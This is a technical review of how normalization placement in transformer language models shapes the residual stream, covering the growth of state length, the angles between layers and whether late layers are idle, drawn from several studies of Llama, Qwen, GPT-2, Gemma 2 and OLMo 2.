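The pattern was the same at all three sizes. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the pre-norm curve had already bent upward after 6.3 billion tokens. Pre-norm models with random weights give roughly the curve that independent updates predict, but the curve is much steeper after training. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the experiment because the layout stays the same and only the weights change.

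Comparisons between layouts are harder to interpret because the models differ so much in quality. The next table gives the evaluation loss and, in brackets, how many of the five runs failed.

| Size | Post-norm | Pre-norm | Peri-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 7.46 (0) | 3.43 (2) | 3.34 (0) |
| 1.5B | 5.38 (1) | 3.29 (0) | 3.18 (0) |
| 3.2B | 4.43 (0) | 3.20 (3) | 3.11 (0) |

A loss of 7.46 corresponds to choosing among about 1,700 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.43 to choosing among 31. The small post-norm models had learned something, since they scored 62% on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50%, but they were still very poor language models even though Kim and colleagues had tuned their learning rate separately. In the trained post-norm models, the gradients also shrank as they passed back to the early layers, so those layers may have learned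 little. Any difference between the post-norm and pre-norm models could come directly from the layout or from the gap in quality.

This confounder has little effect on comparisons of the state's length. Post-norm rescales the sum after every sublayer, so apart from the gains, the state has the same length in a good model as in a bad one. Comparing pre-norm with peri-norm is also fairly safe, because their losses differ by only about 0.1. Comparisons of the state's direction are less safe, because no layout fixes the direction in advance.

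Kim and colleagues also measured the angle between states in the 400-million-parameter models. Before training, post-norm had the smallest angles. The baseline with equal lengths gives the opposite order, with post-norm states turning by 45° at every step and pre-norm states turning less and less. Short initial updates could explain the mismatch. They would barely turn a post-norm state, which always has the standard length, but could turn a pre-norm state a good deal if its embedding also starts out short. After training, pre-norm states were the most alike from layer to layer. It is unclear whether better-trained post-norm models would show the same ranking.

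In peri-norm, the gains on each update start at 1 and drift to different values at different depths. Kim and colleagues also trained the 400-million and 1.5-billion-parameter models with these gains frozen at 1, and without the extra normalization of the embeddings so that it could not affect the result. These models still had fewer gradient spikes and a lower loss than pre-norm models, though learned gains did slightly better.

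With the gains frozen, every update has the same length, so updates become smaller relative to the state as it grows. In a 24-block model, if the state starts at the length of one update, the 48 updates lengthen it by a factor of 7 when they are all at right angles to each other and to the starting state, and by a factor of at most 49, when they all point in its direction. The measured angles are consistent with this. Kim and colleagues report that the contribution of the "main path", which seems to mean the sublayers, declines in the deeper layers. Learned gains let the later layers compensate with longer updates.

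### A comparison with nearly equal losses

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, largely avoid the problem of unequal quality. They trained small nine-layer student models to imitate Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. When all nine layers trained together, pre-norm ended with a loss of 2.7603 and post-norm with 2.7607.

Ren and colleagues also trained students that grew in depth, starting with three layers and adding three more after each phase of 50,000 steps. Post-norm finished slightly ahead of pre-norm, at 2.7330 against 2.7658. At the output of the first three layers, they measured each token's root-mean-square size, which is its length divided by √d, and took the standard deviation across tokens. Under pre-norm this rose from 5.81 to 19.98 as the model grew, while under post-norm it stayed between 0.07 and 0.19.

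Most of the rise came from the few tokens that mark document boundaries. Under pre-norm, their size went from 119 to 425, while ordinary tokens grew by about 60%, from 7.1 to 11.5. Both kinds stayed below 2.5 under post-norm. The standard deviation makes the growth look much more widespread across tokens than it was.

These figures describe growth during training at one fixed depth, so they can't confirm the exponential curve across layers that Kim and colleagues found. But they do show that a post-norm model can match or beat a pre-norm one while its states stay short, at least in a nine-layer student with one random seed.

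How the depth was introduced also made a large difference. In the pre-norm student that grew in stages, the last three layers together turned the state by about 6°, and skipping them raised the loss by only 0.02. In the pre-norm student whose layers trained together, the figures were about 65° and 2.34. Both students had the same layout, so pre-norm alone cannot explain why the last layers had so little effect in the staged student. Ren and colleagues suspect that the drifting scale of the earlier layers' output contributed, but they observed the scale without changing it, so their evidence is only correlational.

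### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation is random accumulation, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assumes when it treats the state under both pre-norm and peri-norm as a sum of independent updates. To counter the growth, it divides the sum by the square root of the number of sublayers so far, which keeps the length constant if the updates are at right angles to each other and equally long. Random accumulation predicts square-root growth, no consistent alignment between update and state, and the same curve before and after training. It fits the untrained pre-norm models of Kim and colleagues but not the trained ones. It also conflicts with the partial alignment in GPT-2 XL and with the abrupt change in the cosine between update and state that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports halfway through Llama 3.1 70B.

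Alignment between the updates and the state makes the state's length grow faster, but not exponentially. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that addition tends to lengthen the state unless updates systematically oppose it. Early in training, when updates point roughly along the original embedding, the length can grow in proportion to the number of layers. Updates of fixed length can't produce faster growth than that over many layers.

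The same limit undermines a derivation in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), which attributes exponential growth to the additive rule itself. It starts from a correct identity for a state r and an update f:

‖r + f‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r · f + ‖f‖²

It then assumes that f lines up with r, yet drops the middle term, which measures their alignment. More importantly, the result is exponential only if the ratio ‖f‖/‖r‖ stays constant from layer to layer. Pre-norm removes ‖r‖ from the sublayer's input, so the additive rule alone can't keep that ratio constant, and the layers have to learn to do so during training.

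The overwriting explanation gives a reason for models to learn exponential growth. Franke and colleagues derive it from the fact that after L random updates of length 1, the state is about √L long, so a layer must write an update of about that length to replace the state's content. One such layer makes the state grow only once, but the growth is exponential if every layer writes an update at right angles to the state whose length is a fixed fraction c of the state's current length, because each layer then multiplies the state's length by √(1 + c²).

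Overwriting therefore predicts a constant ratio of update length to state length, which is roughly what Heimersheim and Turner measured in GPT-2 XL. It also predicts that models will lengthen their later updates if they can. The small advantage of learned over frozen gains in peri-norm models is consistent with this, though extra adjustable parameters often help a little. A more direct test would make erasing easy, for example by giving each sublayer the true length of the state, and check whether the growth disappears.

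Weight decay is one proposed explanation of where the growth is located. It shrinks the weights a little at every training step, which penalizes large weights in late layers. Heimersheim and Turner first inferred that the growth must be useful enough to outweigh this penalty, since OPT and GPT-Neo were trained with a decay of 0.1 and Pythia with 0.01. They later added that many training programs exempt the LayerNorm gains from decay. A model could then lengthen its updates through the gains without penalty. Franke and colleagues likewise think that the gains on each sublayer's input probably produce the large outputs.

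If Heimersheim and Turner are right, gains exempt from weight decay should rise with depth while the decayed matrices stay about level, and applying decay to the gains should reduce the growth or move it elsewhere. The evidence is mixed. Their measurements can't separate the gains from the matrices that follow them, because their software merged the two. They also cite an earlier analysis, *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, in which the matrices that write to the residual stream grew with depth while those that read from it did not. Gains on the input would not cause that pattern.

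Weight decay probably doesn't cause the growth. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) took a pre-norm model near the point in training where its activations peak and continued training it with and without decay. The median size of the coordinates kept rising without decay, but with decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. They also found that the peak size of the largest activations varied roughly as one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so ten times as much decay would lower the peak about threefold. Ren and colleagues trained their student models without weight decay, and the pre-norm states still grew. Both results suggest that decay limits growth, but they concern growth over training time, and decay might affect the curve across layers differently.

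### What pre-norm permits

Under pre-norm, the length of the state has little direct effect on what the next sublayer computes, but a longer state weakens the gradient that passes back through the sublayer's normalization. McClendon and colleagues argue that this combination makes large activations useful to the model. The final normalization also removes the length before the model scores tokens, so training can produce almost any length curve under pre-norm. With random weights, the length grows slowly, roughly as the square root of depth. Training makes the growth exponential by making later updates longer, and in GPT-2 XL also by partly aligning them with the state.

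Peri-norm allows the same thing in principle, but only through its output gains, and the trained models of Kim and colleagues made moderate use of this. Post-norm doesn't allow it, so a flat curve in a post-norm model results from the layout and carries almost no information about learning. The layers might still learn to make stronger updates relative to the state, but that would show up in the angular step.

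A language model can perform well without this growth. Franke and colleagues trained 500-million-parameter models on 5 to 70 billion tokens and compared a pre-norm baseline with nGPT, which holds the state's length at 1. The baseline's length grew exponentially with depth, yet nGPT reached a lower loss at every token count. nGPT also normalizes its weights, so its advantage may have little to do with the length of the state.

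Pre-norm allows other growth curves, so exponential growth across many pre-norm families is evidence about which curve training tends to produce. All these experiments used models trained on ordinary text, so whether the growth depends on language remains open. A pre-norm model trained on shuffled tokens might develop the same curve.

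## Why do late layers seem to turn the state so little?

In most trained pre-norm models, the states before and after a late layer point in almost the same direction. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) reported this for seven sizes of Meta's OPT, all with a typical cosine similarity above 0.95 between successive states. In the largest, with 175 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.99 from the second layer onward, an angle of about 8°. The direction changed most in the first layer. The paper attributed the small changes to the state being much longer than the update around both the attention and MLP sublayers, so that adding the update barely turns it.

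They wanted to make the model run faster, and for that they only needed each layer's input to resemble the previous layer's. A small predictor could then guess in advance which attention heads and neurons the next layer would need. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same kind of measurement. It studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on logic and maths problems and found adjacent-layer similarities above 95% in a group of layers near the output, for example layers 23 to 28. It labelled these layers idle because they seemed to add little new information.

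Whether late layers turn the state little is a separate question from whether they matter little for the output and whether pre-norm causes either. The cosine between adjacent layers is direct evidence only on the first question, and even there it can mislead.

### How much can an "idle" layer do?

A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18°, and several such steps can add up to a large turn. Suppose six layers in a row each have this cosine similarity between input and output, and each writes an update at right angles to the starting state and all earlier updates. The cosines then multiply, so the six layers together turn the state by 43°, even though each layer alone is on the borderline of being idle.

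The cosine also depends on how much all states have in common. Csordás, Manning and Potts, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found similarities close to 1 between many neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They attribute this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's states to crowd into a narrow range of directions. If 95% of a state's squared length lies along one direction that every token shares, the cosine would still be 0.95 after a layer replaced the whole remainder, including everything that distinguishes this token from the others, with new content of the same length at right angles to the old. Subtracting the average state first would remove this problem, but Shao and colleagues compare the raw states.

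Csordás, Manning and Potts consider it more informative to compare the length of each update with the length of the state it is added to. They measured this ratio on ten examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the layers, fell sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B versions showed a similar drop.

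The updates also changed direction relative to the state near the middle of the model. Through much of the first half they pointed partly against the state, which Csordás, Manning and Potts interpret as erasing features. In the second half they pointed partly along it, and that part of an update lengthens the state without turning it. The late layers of this model therefore do turn the state less, because their updates are shorter relative to the state and more of each update lengthens the state.

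### Can a small turn matter for the output?

Suppose a model with 4,096 coordinates normalizes the final state to length 64 before scoring tokens. Turning that state by 5° moves it by a distance of 5.6. If this movement points along the difference between two tokens' output vectors, and that difference has length 1, the gap between the tokens' scores changes by 5.6 and the odds of one against the other change by a factor of about 270. If the movement is instead in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero, the same 5° turn leaves the scores unchanged.

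Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the importance of layers in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping them one at a time. Skipping a late layer had little effect on what the layers after it computed, but it changed the predicted probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. They then skipped layers only for the earlier part of a text. Skipping layers in the second half of the network made almost no difference to the predictions for the later part. They conclude that late layers mostly refine the prediction of the next token and don't compute results for other tokens to use. They recorded the largest change across tokens and prompts, so a layer that matters only in rare cases can still show a large effect.

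A different test makes late layers look much less useful. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models without retraining them. They then scored the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Deleting a layer beyond about the 18th usually lowered the score only slightly and sometimes raised it.

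Both results can be right. An MMLU score changes only when the model's top-ranked answer changes, so it misses changes in probability that leave that answer the same. Csordás, Manning and Potts also cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers hurt MMLU performance little but mathematics more, so a layer that is redundant for one task can be necessary for another.

Shao and colleagues hypothesize that harder tasks leave fewer layers idle. If so, hard problems should shift influence toward the later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts tested this with a depth score, the average position of a model's layers weighted by their effect on later tokens. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts that had to be combined to answer a question. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports that effective depth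 stays the same across task difficulties. Training for long chains of reasoning didn't increase it, and larger models used roughly the same fraction of their layers. These results fit better with layers having fixed roles than with some layers contributing only when a problem is hard.

### Does a longer state dilute late updates?

Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of late layers to pre-norm, an argument often called dilution. Pre-norm gives every sublayer an input of standard size, so if the weights are about the same size at every depth, the updates have about the same length. As the state grows, each new update then makes up a smaller share of it.

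They develop this idea with derivatives. A small change in the state that enters a sublayer comes out as the same change plus whatever the sublayer adds in response. Normalization divides by σ, the standard deviation of the state's coordinates, so the added part shrinks as σ grows. Sun and colleagues limit the derivative of the whole stack by a product over the layers:

∏ (1 + A/σₗ + B/σₗ²)

A and B are constants that depend on the network's weights, and σₗ is the value of σ at layer l. If σ² grows exponentially with depth, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays below a fixed limit however many layers there are. Late layers then pass the state on almost unchanged.

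The argument's weak point is its assumption that A and B stay constant, meaning that late layers don't have larger weights or gains than early ones. Under that assumption, the variance can't grow exponentially either. The paper's formula multiplies the variance σ² by 1 + 1/σ at each layer, up to an overall constant. Once σ is large, this adds about one half to σ per layer, so σ² grows only quadratically. Late layers would still approach the identity, but slowly, and the product would have no fixed limit. Exponential growth requires updates that lengthen with depth, and the weights that lengthen them can also raise A and B. If A grows as fast as σ, the term A/σ doesn't shrink.

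If every update were at right angles to the state, GPT-2 XL's growth of 4.5% per block would require updates 0.30 times as long as the state. Each update would then turn the state by arctan 0.30, or 17°, at every depth. The table compares this path with two others that also lengthen the state 4.9-fold over 36 blocks.

| Updates | Angular step 1 | Angular step 18 | Angular step 36 | Angle from start to end |
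|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles, fixed fraction of the state | 17° | 17° | 17° | 78° |
| Right angles, all of equal length | 38° | 13° | 9° | 78° |
| Along the state | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |

The state's length grows by the same amount in all three rows, but only the second shows dilution, so growth alone doesn't imply that late layers are weak. How much a layer turns the state depends on how long its update is relative to the state and how much of the update points sideways. The 95% threshold can also miss turning that builds up across layers. In the first path, the adjacent-layer cosine is 0.957 throughout, so all 36 blocks would count as idle even though together they turn the state by 78°.

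GPT-2 XL's real updates are shorter and point partly along the state, so its angular step must be smaller than 17°. But the updates grow about as fast as the state for most of the network, contrary to what dilution assumes.

The ratio does fall in Llama 3.1 70B, but mostly near the middle layers. A state that slowly accumulates length would produce a gradual decline instead. Csordás, Manning and Potts suggest that weight decay may keep the late layers' weights from growing enough to match the growth of the state. That may explain a general decline, but it doesn't obviously explain a sudden one.

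Their results for Qwen3 are even harder to explain by normalization placement alone. The ratio of update to state is more stable in Qwen3 than in Llama 3.1, especially at 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model seems to use all its layers, and its early layers matter less than its late ones. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 are both pre-norm, so normalization placement can't account for the difference between them.

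Sun and colleagues offer more direct evidence of near-identity layers in Llama 2 7B. They plotted each block's Jacobian, which shows how each output coordinate responds to each input coordinate. The off-diagonal entries faded in deeper blocks. However, they averaged the matrices over tokens before plotting them. The identity part is the same for every token and survives averaging, while responses that differ in sign from token to token cancel out. The plots could therefore mean that late layers do little, or that their effect depends more on the token.

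### Two models that differ only in normalization

The best evidence that placement matters comes from a small experiment in the same paper. Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, identical except that one was pre-norm and the other post-norm. They measured the angle between states. They also deleted layers one at a time and tested each resulting model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

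In the pre-norm model, the angle between neighbouring states fell with depth, and deleting almost any layer after the first barely hurt performance. In the post-norm model, the early layers turned the state only slightly and were easy to delete, while the late layers turned it more and deleting them hurt performance more.

Unlike most comparisons of these layouts, this one probably involves models of nearly equal quality. In the paper's main comparison, 130-million-parameter models reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, where lower is better) of 26.73 with pre-norm and 26.95 with post-norm. From 250 million parameters upward, training failed for the post-norm models, which ended with perplexities around 1,400. Sun and colleagues also tested BERT-Large, a much larger post-norm model, and found that its late layers mattered most, but both its training and the task they tested it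 on differed from those of the pre-norm models.

The matched pair shows that placement can change which layers turn the state most, but it doesn't show that dilution is the reason. Without dilution, the random-update baseline predicts the same angular step at every depth of a post-norm model, yet the observed step increases with depth. Something about training must produce the increase, perhaps the weak gradients that Kim and colleagues found in the early layers of post-norm models. Random updates alone would produce the falling angle in the pre-norm model.

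Pre-norm does not force late layers to be weak either. In Ren and colleagues' pre-norm student models, the last layers turned the state far more when all layers trained together than when the model grew in stages.

The angles that Sun and colleagues report are more reliable as comparisons than as absolute values. They divide each angle by 180°, so 0.2, which they treat as highly similar, is 36°, twice the angle at which Shao and colleagues call a layer idle. For a modified pre-norm model, they report that most layers differ from their neighbours by more than 0.6, or 108°. To turn the state by more than 90°, an update has to cancel all of the state's length in its old direction and add some in the opposite direction. Most layers of a working model are unlikely to do this, so the plots may use some other scale.

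### Changing the scale of late layers

If dilution is the problem, controlling the state's length should help. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input to layer l by 1/√l. At 130 million parameters, this kept the output variance of the deepest layer to about 25, compared with 175 in the ordinary pre-norm model, and perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76. At 1 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 17.02 to 15.71, and at 7 billion, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. At the smallest size, they also found larger angles between layers. Deleting late layers did more damage than it did without the scaling.

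This method gives late layers smaller inputs, so it is odd that it should strengthen them. If the updates shrink in proportion to the inputs, random updates turn the state by only 4.5° at step 32, compared with 10° under ordinary pre-norm, because the updates shrink more than the state does. To strengthen late layers, training would have to more than make up for this difference.

A later test suggests that LayerNorm Scaling doesn't always make late layers contribute more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examined models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found that the method concentrated computation in the earlier layers. Interventions on late layers affected the rest of the network less than in the unscaled baseline. This conflicts with the deletion results of Sun and colleagues, though the two papers used different models and tests. At the least, the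 method's lower loss doesn't prove that late layers are doing more.

Mix-LN, which uses post-norm in the early layers and pre-norm in the later ones, is meant to combine the benefits of both. Sun and colleagues placed the switch after the first quarter of the layers. Their Mix-LN models reached a perplexity of 26.07 at 130 million parameters and 21.39 at 250 million, compared with 21.92 for ordinary pre-norm at the larger size. Training failed at 350 million and 1 billion. The original work on Mix-LN had trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 50,000 steps, while Sun and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000. Their Mix-LN comparison covers only perplexity and accuracy after fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the layout changed the state's path.

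*SiameseNorm* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) combines pre-norm and post-norm by keeping two running sums for each token. Both start from the token's embedding and receive every sublayer's update. The model normalizes one sum after each addition, as in post-norm, and leaves the other unnormalized, as in pre-norm. Each sublayer reads a combination of the two.

The main comparison between SiameseNorm and pre-norm used models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. At a learning rate of 0.001, SiameseNorm reached a perplexity of 10.43 and pre-norm 10.84. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active per token, the perplexities were 7.76 for SiameseNorm and 7.92 for pre-norm. Removing a single layer also raised the loss more in SiameseNorm than in pre-norm.

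The second sum accounts for only part of the improvement. SiameseNorm also shrinks the updates that go into the normalized sum, by a factor that grows with depth. When Li and colleagues added that scaling to HybridNorm, an existing design with one sum, its perplexity was 10.65, an improvement over pre-norm nearly half as large as SiameseNorm's. With neither the scaling nor an extra normalization of each sublayer's input, SiameseNorm's perplexity was 10.88, slightly worse than pre-norm's.

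| Change | Effect on perplexity | Measured the path? | Deleted layers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm Scaling | 26.73 to 25.76 at 130M; 17.02 to 15.71 at 1B | Yes, angles at 130M | Yes |
| Mix-LN, as tested by Sun and colleagues | 26.73 to 26.07 at 130M; failed at 350M and 1B | No | No |
| SiameseNorm | 10.84 to 10.43 at 1.3B | Length only | Yes |

The perplexities in different papers aren't comparable, because the training data differ. The learning rate can also change the ranking within one paper. HybridNorm beat pre-norm at a learning rate of 0.0004, with a perplexity of 10.91 against 11.21, but its training diverged at 0.001. A layout can therefore look better or worse for reasons unrelated to how far its late layers turn the state.

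Li and colleagues interpret their deletion results as better use of depth. The larger losses suggest that each layer contributes more to the output. They don't show that late layers turn the state further, because the main comparison reports state lengths but not angles. Measuring those angles would also require deciding which of a token's two sums to follow, or how to combine them.

A side experiment in the same work comes closer to testing dilution. Li and colleagues normalized the embeddings of an ordinary pre-norm model, which raised the state's initial length from about 2 to about 45. A sideways update of length 2 would turn the shorter state by 45° but the longer one by only 2.5°. Perplexity rose by 0.4, as one would expect if a long state weakens the updates that follow, although here the effect would be strongest in the early layers. Li and colleagues didn't report how much the layers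 adjusted by writing longer updates.

Training deeper models tests the usefulness of extra layers more directly. Li and colleagues compared models of different depths, each with about 390 million parameters. Pre-norm did best with 17 layers and SiameseNorm with 33. The perplexity gap between the two designs was 1.32 points at 10 layers and 2.04 at 80. The deeper models were also narrower, so these results reflect reduced width as well as added depth.

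*LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes another way to control scale with depth, trained models of up to 512 layers. Pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. LayerNorm Scaling and peri-norm began to get worse beyond 96 layers, and they still broke down with depth even when each method used its own best learning rate. Both limit the growth of the state's length more than pre-norm does, so this growth can't be the only thing that stops a model from using more layers.

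## What do RMSNorm and extra normalization around sublayers change?

Pythia and Llama 3 are both pre-norm, but Pythia uses LayerNorm and Llama 3 uses RMSNorm. In trained models, this difference seems to affect a token's path through the residual stream only slightly. Normalizing the sublayers' outputs, as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 do, affects the path much more, because it largely fixes how far each sublayer can move a token.

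### The direction that LayerNorm removes

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe LayerNorm's mean subtraction geometrically. Let **1** be the vector whose d coordinates all equal 1. Subtracting the mean removes the part of x that lies along **1**:

x⊥ = x − m**1**, where m = (x · **1**)/d

LayerNorm then rescales x⊥ to length √d and applies the gains and the offset. The gains and the offset can't restore what the subtraction removed, because they are the same for every token while m varies between tokens. RMSNorm rescales x itself, so it keeps the part along **1**.

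In a pre-norm LayerNorm model, every sublayer and the final scoring step receive the state through a LayerNorm. Adding the same number to every coordinate of a state therefore doesn't change the later sublayers' outputs or the final scores. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) uses this redundancy to convert pre-norm LayerNorm models into RMSNorm models, and claims that the two are equivalent in training and inference.

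The raw path can still change a great deal. For example, two small models, A and B, each with four coordinates and two blocks, could be identical except that B's first block also adds 3 to every coordinate and its second block subtracts it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, −2, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 0, 0) |
| After block 1 | (2, −2, 2, −2) | (5, 1, 5, 1) |
| After block 2 | (4, −4, 2, −2) | (4, −4, 2, −2) |
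| Path length | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Angular steps | 45°, 18° | 67°, 58° |
| Turning angle | 90° | 145° |

With gains of 1 and no offset, LayerNorm turns both (2, −2, 2, −2) and (5, 1, 5, 1) into (1, −1, 1, −1), so the second block gets the same input in both models. Their predictions are also identical, but model B's path is more than twice as long and appears to double back. Subtracting the mean from every state before measuring makes the two paths identical, and in this kind of model it removes nothing that any sublayer uses.

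RMSNorm removes this freedom. It turns the second state into (1.39, 0.28, 1.39, 0.28), so the shift changes the next sublayer's input. In an RMSNorm model, the mean can carry information, and a researcher shouldn't subtract it without a reason.

With either type of normalization, multiplying the embeddings and every update in a pre-norm model by ten makes every state ten times as long without changing the predictions. Angles and ratios of lengths stay the same. Gupta and colleagues found an average state length of 12 in Llama 3 8B and 812 in GPT-Neo 1.3B, but we can't tell from that gap alone which model changes its token representations more.

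### How far do trained states lie along it?

Gupta and colleagues tested how much LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes in practice by passing a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven pre-norm models. They measured the angle between each state and the all-ones vector, averaged over layers. An angle of 90° means the coordinates average to zero. The last column gives the spread expected for random directions, about 1/√d radians.

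| Model | Type | Mean angle | Standard deviation | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.48° | 3.20° | 1.43° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.63° | 1.84° | 1.27° |
| Pythia 1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.88° | 1.84° | 1.27° |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.74° | 1.68° | 0.90° |
| Pythia 6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.27° | 1.58° | 0.90° |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | 89.47° | 0.15° | 0.90° |
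| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 90.01° | 0.15° | 0.90° |

A state 2° from perpendicular to the all-ones vector has about 0.1% of its squared length along that vector, so subtracting the mean removes almost nothing in six of the seven models. In GPT-2 XL it removes about 4% of the squared length, but the effect on the angular step is still small. If two successive states share a component of that size and their remaining parts have a cosine of 0.900, the cosine between the full states is 0.904.

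Gupta and colleagues conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant and that near-right angles are to be expected in spaces with so many dimensions. The average angles fit that explanation better than their spreads do. The angles vary more in the LayerNorm models than they would for random directions, and about six times less in the two Llama models. Anisotropy might explain the small spread in the Llama models, since states that point in similar directions make nearly the same angle with any fixed vector. Training might also push the mean towards zero. Averaging over layers could hide a few layers where the component is larger.

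Kim and colleagues swapped LayerNorm for RMSNorm in their 400-million-parameter peri-norm model and saw no notable difference in performance. Given this result and the measured angles, the type of normalization probably doesn't explain much of why, for example, Pythia's paths differ from Llama 3's.

The gains affect direction more than the mean does. Gupta and colleagues also measured how far normalization rotates a state before it enters a sublayer. In Llama 3 8B the average rotation was 20° before attention and 25° before the MLP, and in GPT-Neo it was 49° and 53°. RMSNorm without gains wouldn't rotate the state at all, so in Llama the whole rotation comes from unequal gains. A path made of sublayer inputs therefore differs from one made of states, and each layer distorts it with its own gains.

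### When the gain sets the length of the step

Under peri-norm and output-norm, the sublayer computes a vector z, and RMSNorm rescales it to a vector ẑ of length √d. The gains then multiply each coordinate, which gives the update u = g ⊙ ẑ. Its squared length is

‖u‖² = Σᵢ gᵢ² ẑᵢ²

If all the gains equal some number g, the output has length |g|√d for every token in every text. If the gains differ, the input can affect the length only by changing how much of the output lies in coordinates with larger or smaller gains.

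If a model has 4,096 coordinates, and half of the gains are 0.5 and half are 1.5, the length of a normalized sublayer output could be anywhere between 32 and 96. But an output in a random direction spreads almost evenly over the coordinates, so its normalized length is about 72, with a standard deviation of less than 1%. The length depends much more on the input when a sublayer concentrates its output in a few coordinates.

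This affects any study that compares the speed of a token's path across prompts. A pre-norm sublayer can write a short update for one token and a very long one for another. In Gemma 2, the speed depends mostly on the layer, and a researcher could estimate it from the stored gains without running any text. Training still shapes the speeds because it sets the gains, but each layer applies the same gains to every prompt, so they can't reflect how hard a question is.

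If the researcher records the state once per block, the step length again depends partly on the input, because each step is the sum of an attention update and an MLP update. If each update has length 1 and the angle between them is φ, the sum has length 2cos(φ/2), which is 1.73 at 60°, 1.41 at 90° and 1.00 at 120°. Differences in measured speed therefore reflect how closely the attention and MLP updates align in direction.

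The state's length also becomes easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues approximate the variance under peri-norm as

Var(xₗ₊₁) ≈ Var(xₗ) + β₀

where β₀ is the roughly constant variance of a normalized update. This leaves out any correlation between the update and the state, so a departure from the line can reveal one. In the earlier example, 48 equal updates at right angles made the state seven times as long. Growth by a factor of 20 would require an average cosine of 0.15 between pairs of vectors. Under pre-norm the same growth could come from longer updates, and the final length alone would not separate the two causes.

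### What does the sublayer read?

In both Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, the normalization gains set the length of the update, but only Gemma 2 also normalizes the sublayer's input. OLMo 2 instead normalizes the queries and keys inside attention (QK-norm).

| | Queries and keys | Values | MLP input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peri-norm (Gemma 2) | from the normalized state | from the normalized state | normalized state |
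| Output-norm with QK-norm (OLMo 2) | from the raw state, then normalized | from the raw state | raw state |

QK-norm keeps the length of a state from affecting which tokens attend to which. Under output-norm, however, the values aren't normalized, so a token with a longer state has more influence on the average that attention computes. Suppose a token attends equally to two others whose value vectors are at right angles, and the first has a state three times as long as the second's. Under output-norm, the average points 18° away from the first token's value vector. Under peri-norm, with value vectors of equal length, it points 45° away. The output normalization can't correct this because it rescales the average after attention has mixed the values.

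The MLP can also respond to the state's length. Many recent models use an activation called SwiGLU, which passes one set of coordinates through the function SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) and multiplies the result by another set. *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) notes that SiLU is nearly linear for small inputs and close to a hard on-off gate for large ones. An input of −1 produces a response 37% as large as an input of +1, with the opposite sign. When both inputs are ten times larger, the negative response is less than 0.01% as large as the positive one. An output-norm MLP with SwiGLU therefore computes something different when the state is longer, even if the state's direction is the same.

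Kim and colleagues regard QK-norm as playing the same role as normalizing the sublayer's input. That is reasonable for the queries and keys, but QK-norm doesn't normalize the values or the MLP's input. When they trained both designs, performance and stability were similar overall, with a slight advantage for full peri-norm at the two smaller sizes. Similar losses don't imply that the residual stream evolves similarly across layers. Doubling the length of one token's state in Gemma 2 leaves that token's input to the next sublayer unchanged. In OLMo 2 it doubles that input, so the state's length can affect what the sublayer computes.

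### Keeping the state on a sphere

Loshchilov and colleagues designed nGPT, the normalized transformer, to hold the state itself at length 1. Each sublayer proposes a vector s of length 1, and the state moves part of the way toward it:

h ← Norm(h + α(s − h))

Here Norm rescales the result to length 1 without gains. The step size α is a learned vector with one entry per coordinate, but treating it as a single number approximates the geometry well. In that case, if s is perpendicular to h, the state turns by an angle whose tangent is α/(1 − α).

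Loshchilov and colleagues started α at 0.05 and trained two models on web text. The angular steps below follow from their reported averages if the proposals are at right angles to the state.

| | α | Angular step |
|---|---|---|
| Both models at the start | 0.05 | 3° |
| 24 layers, attention | 0.25 | 18° |
| 24 layers, MLP | 0.37 | 30° |
| 36 layers, attention | 0.20 | 14° |
| 36 layers, MLP | 0.32 | 25° |

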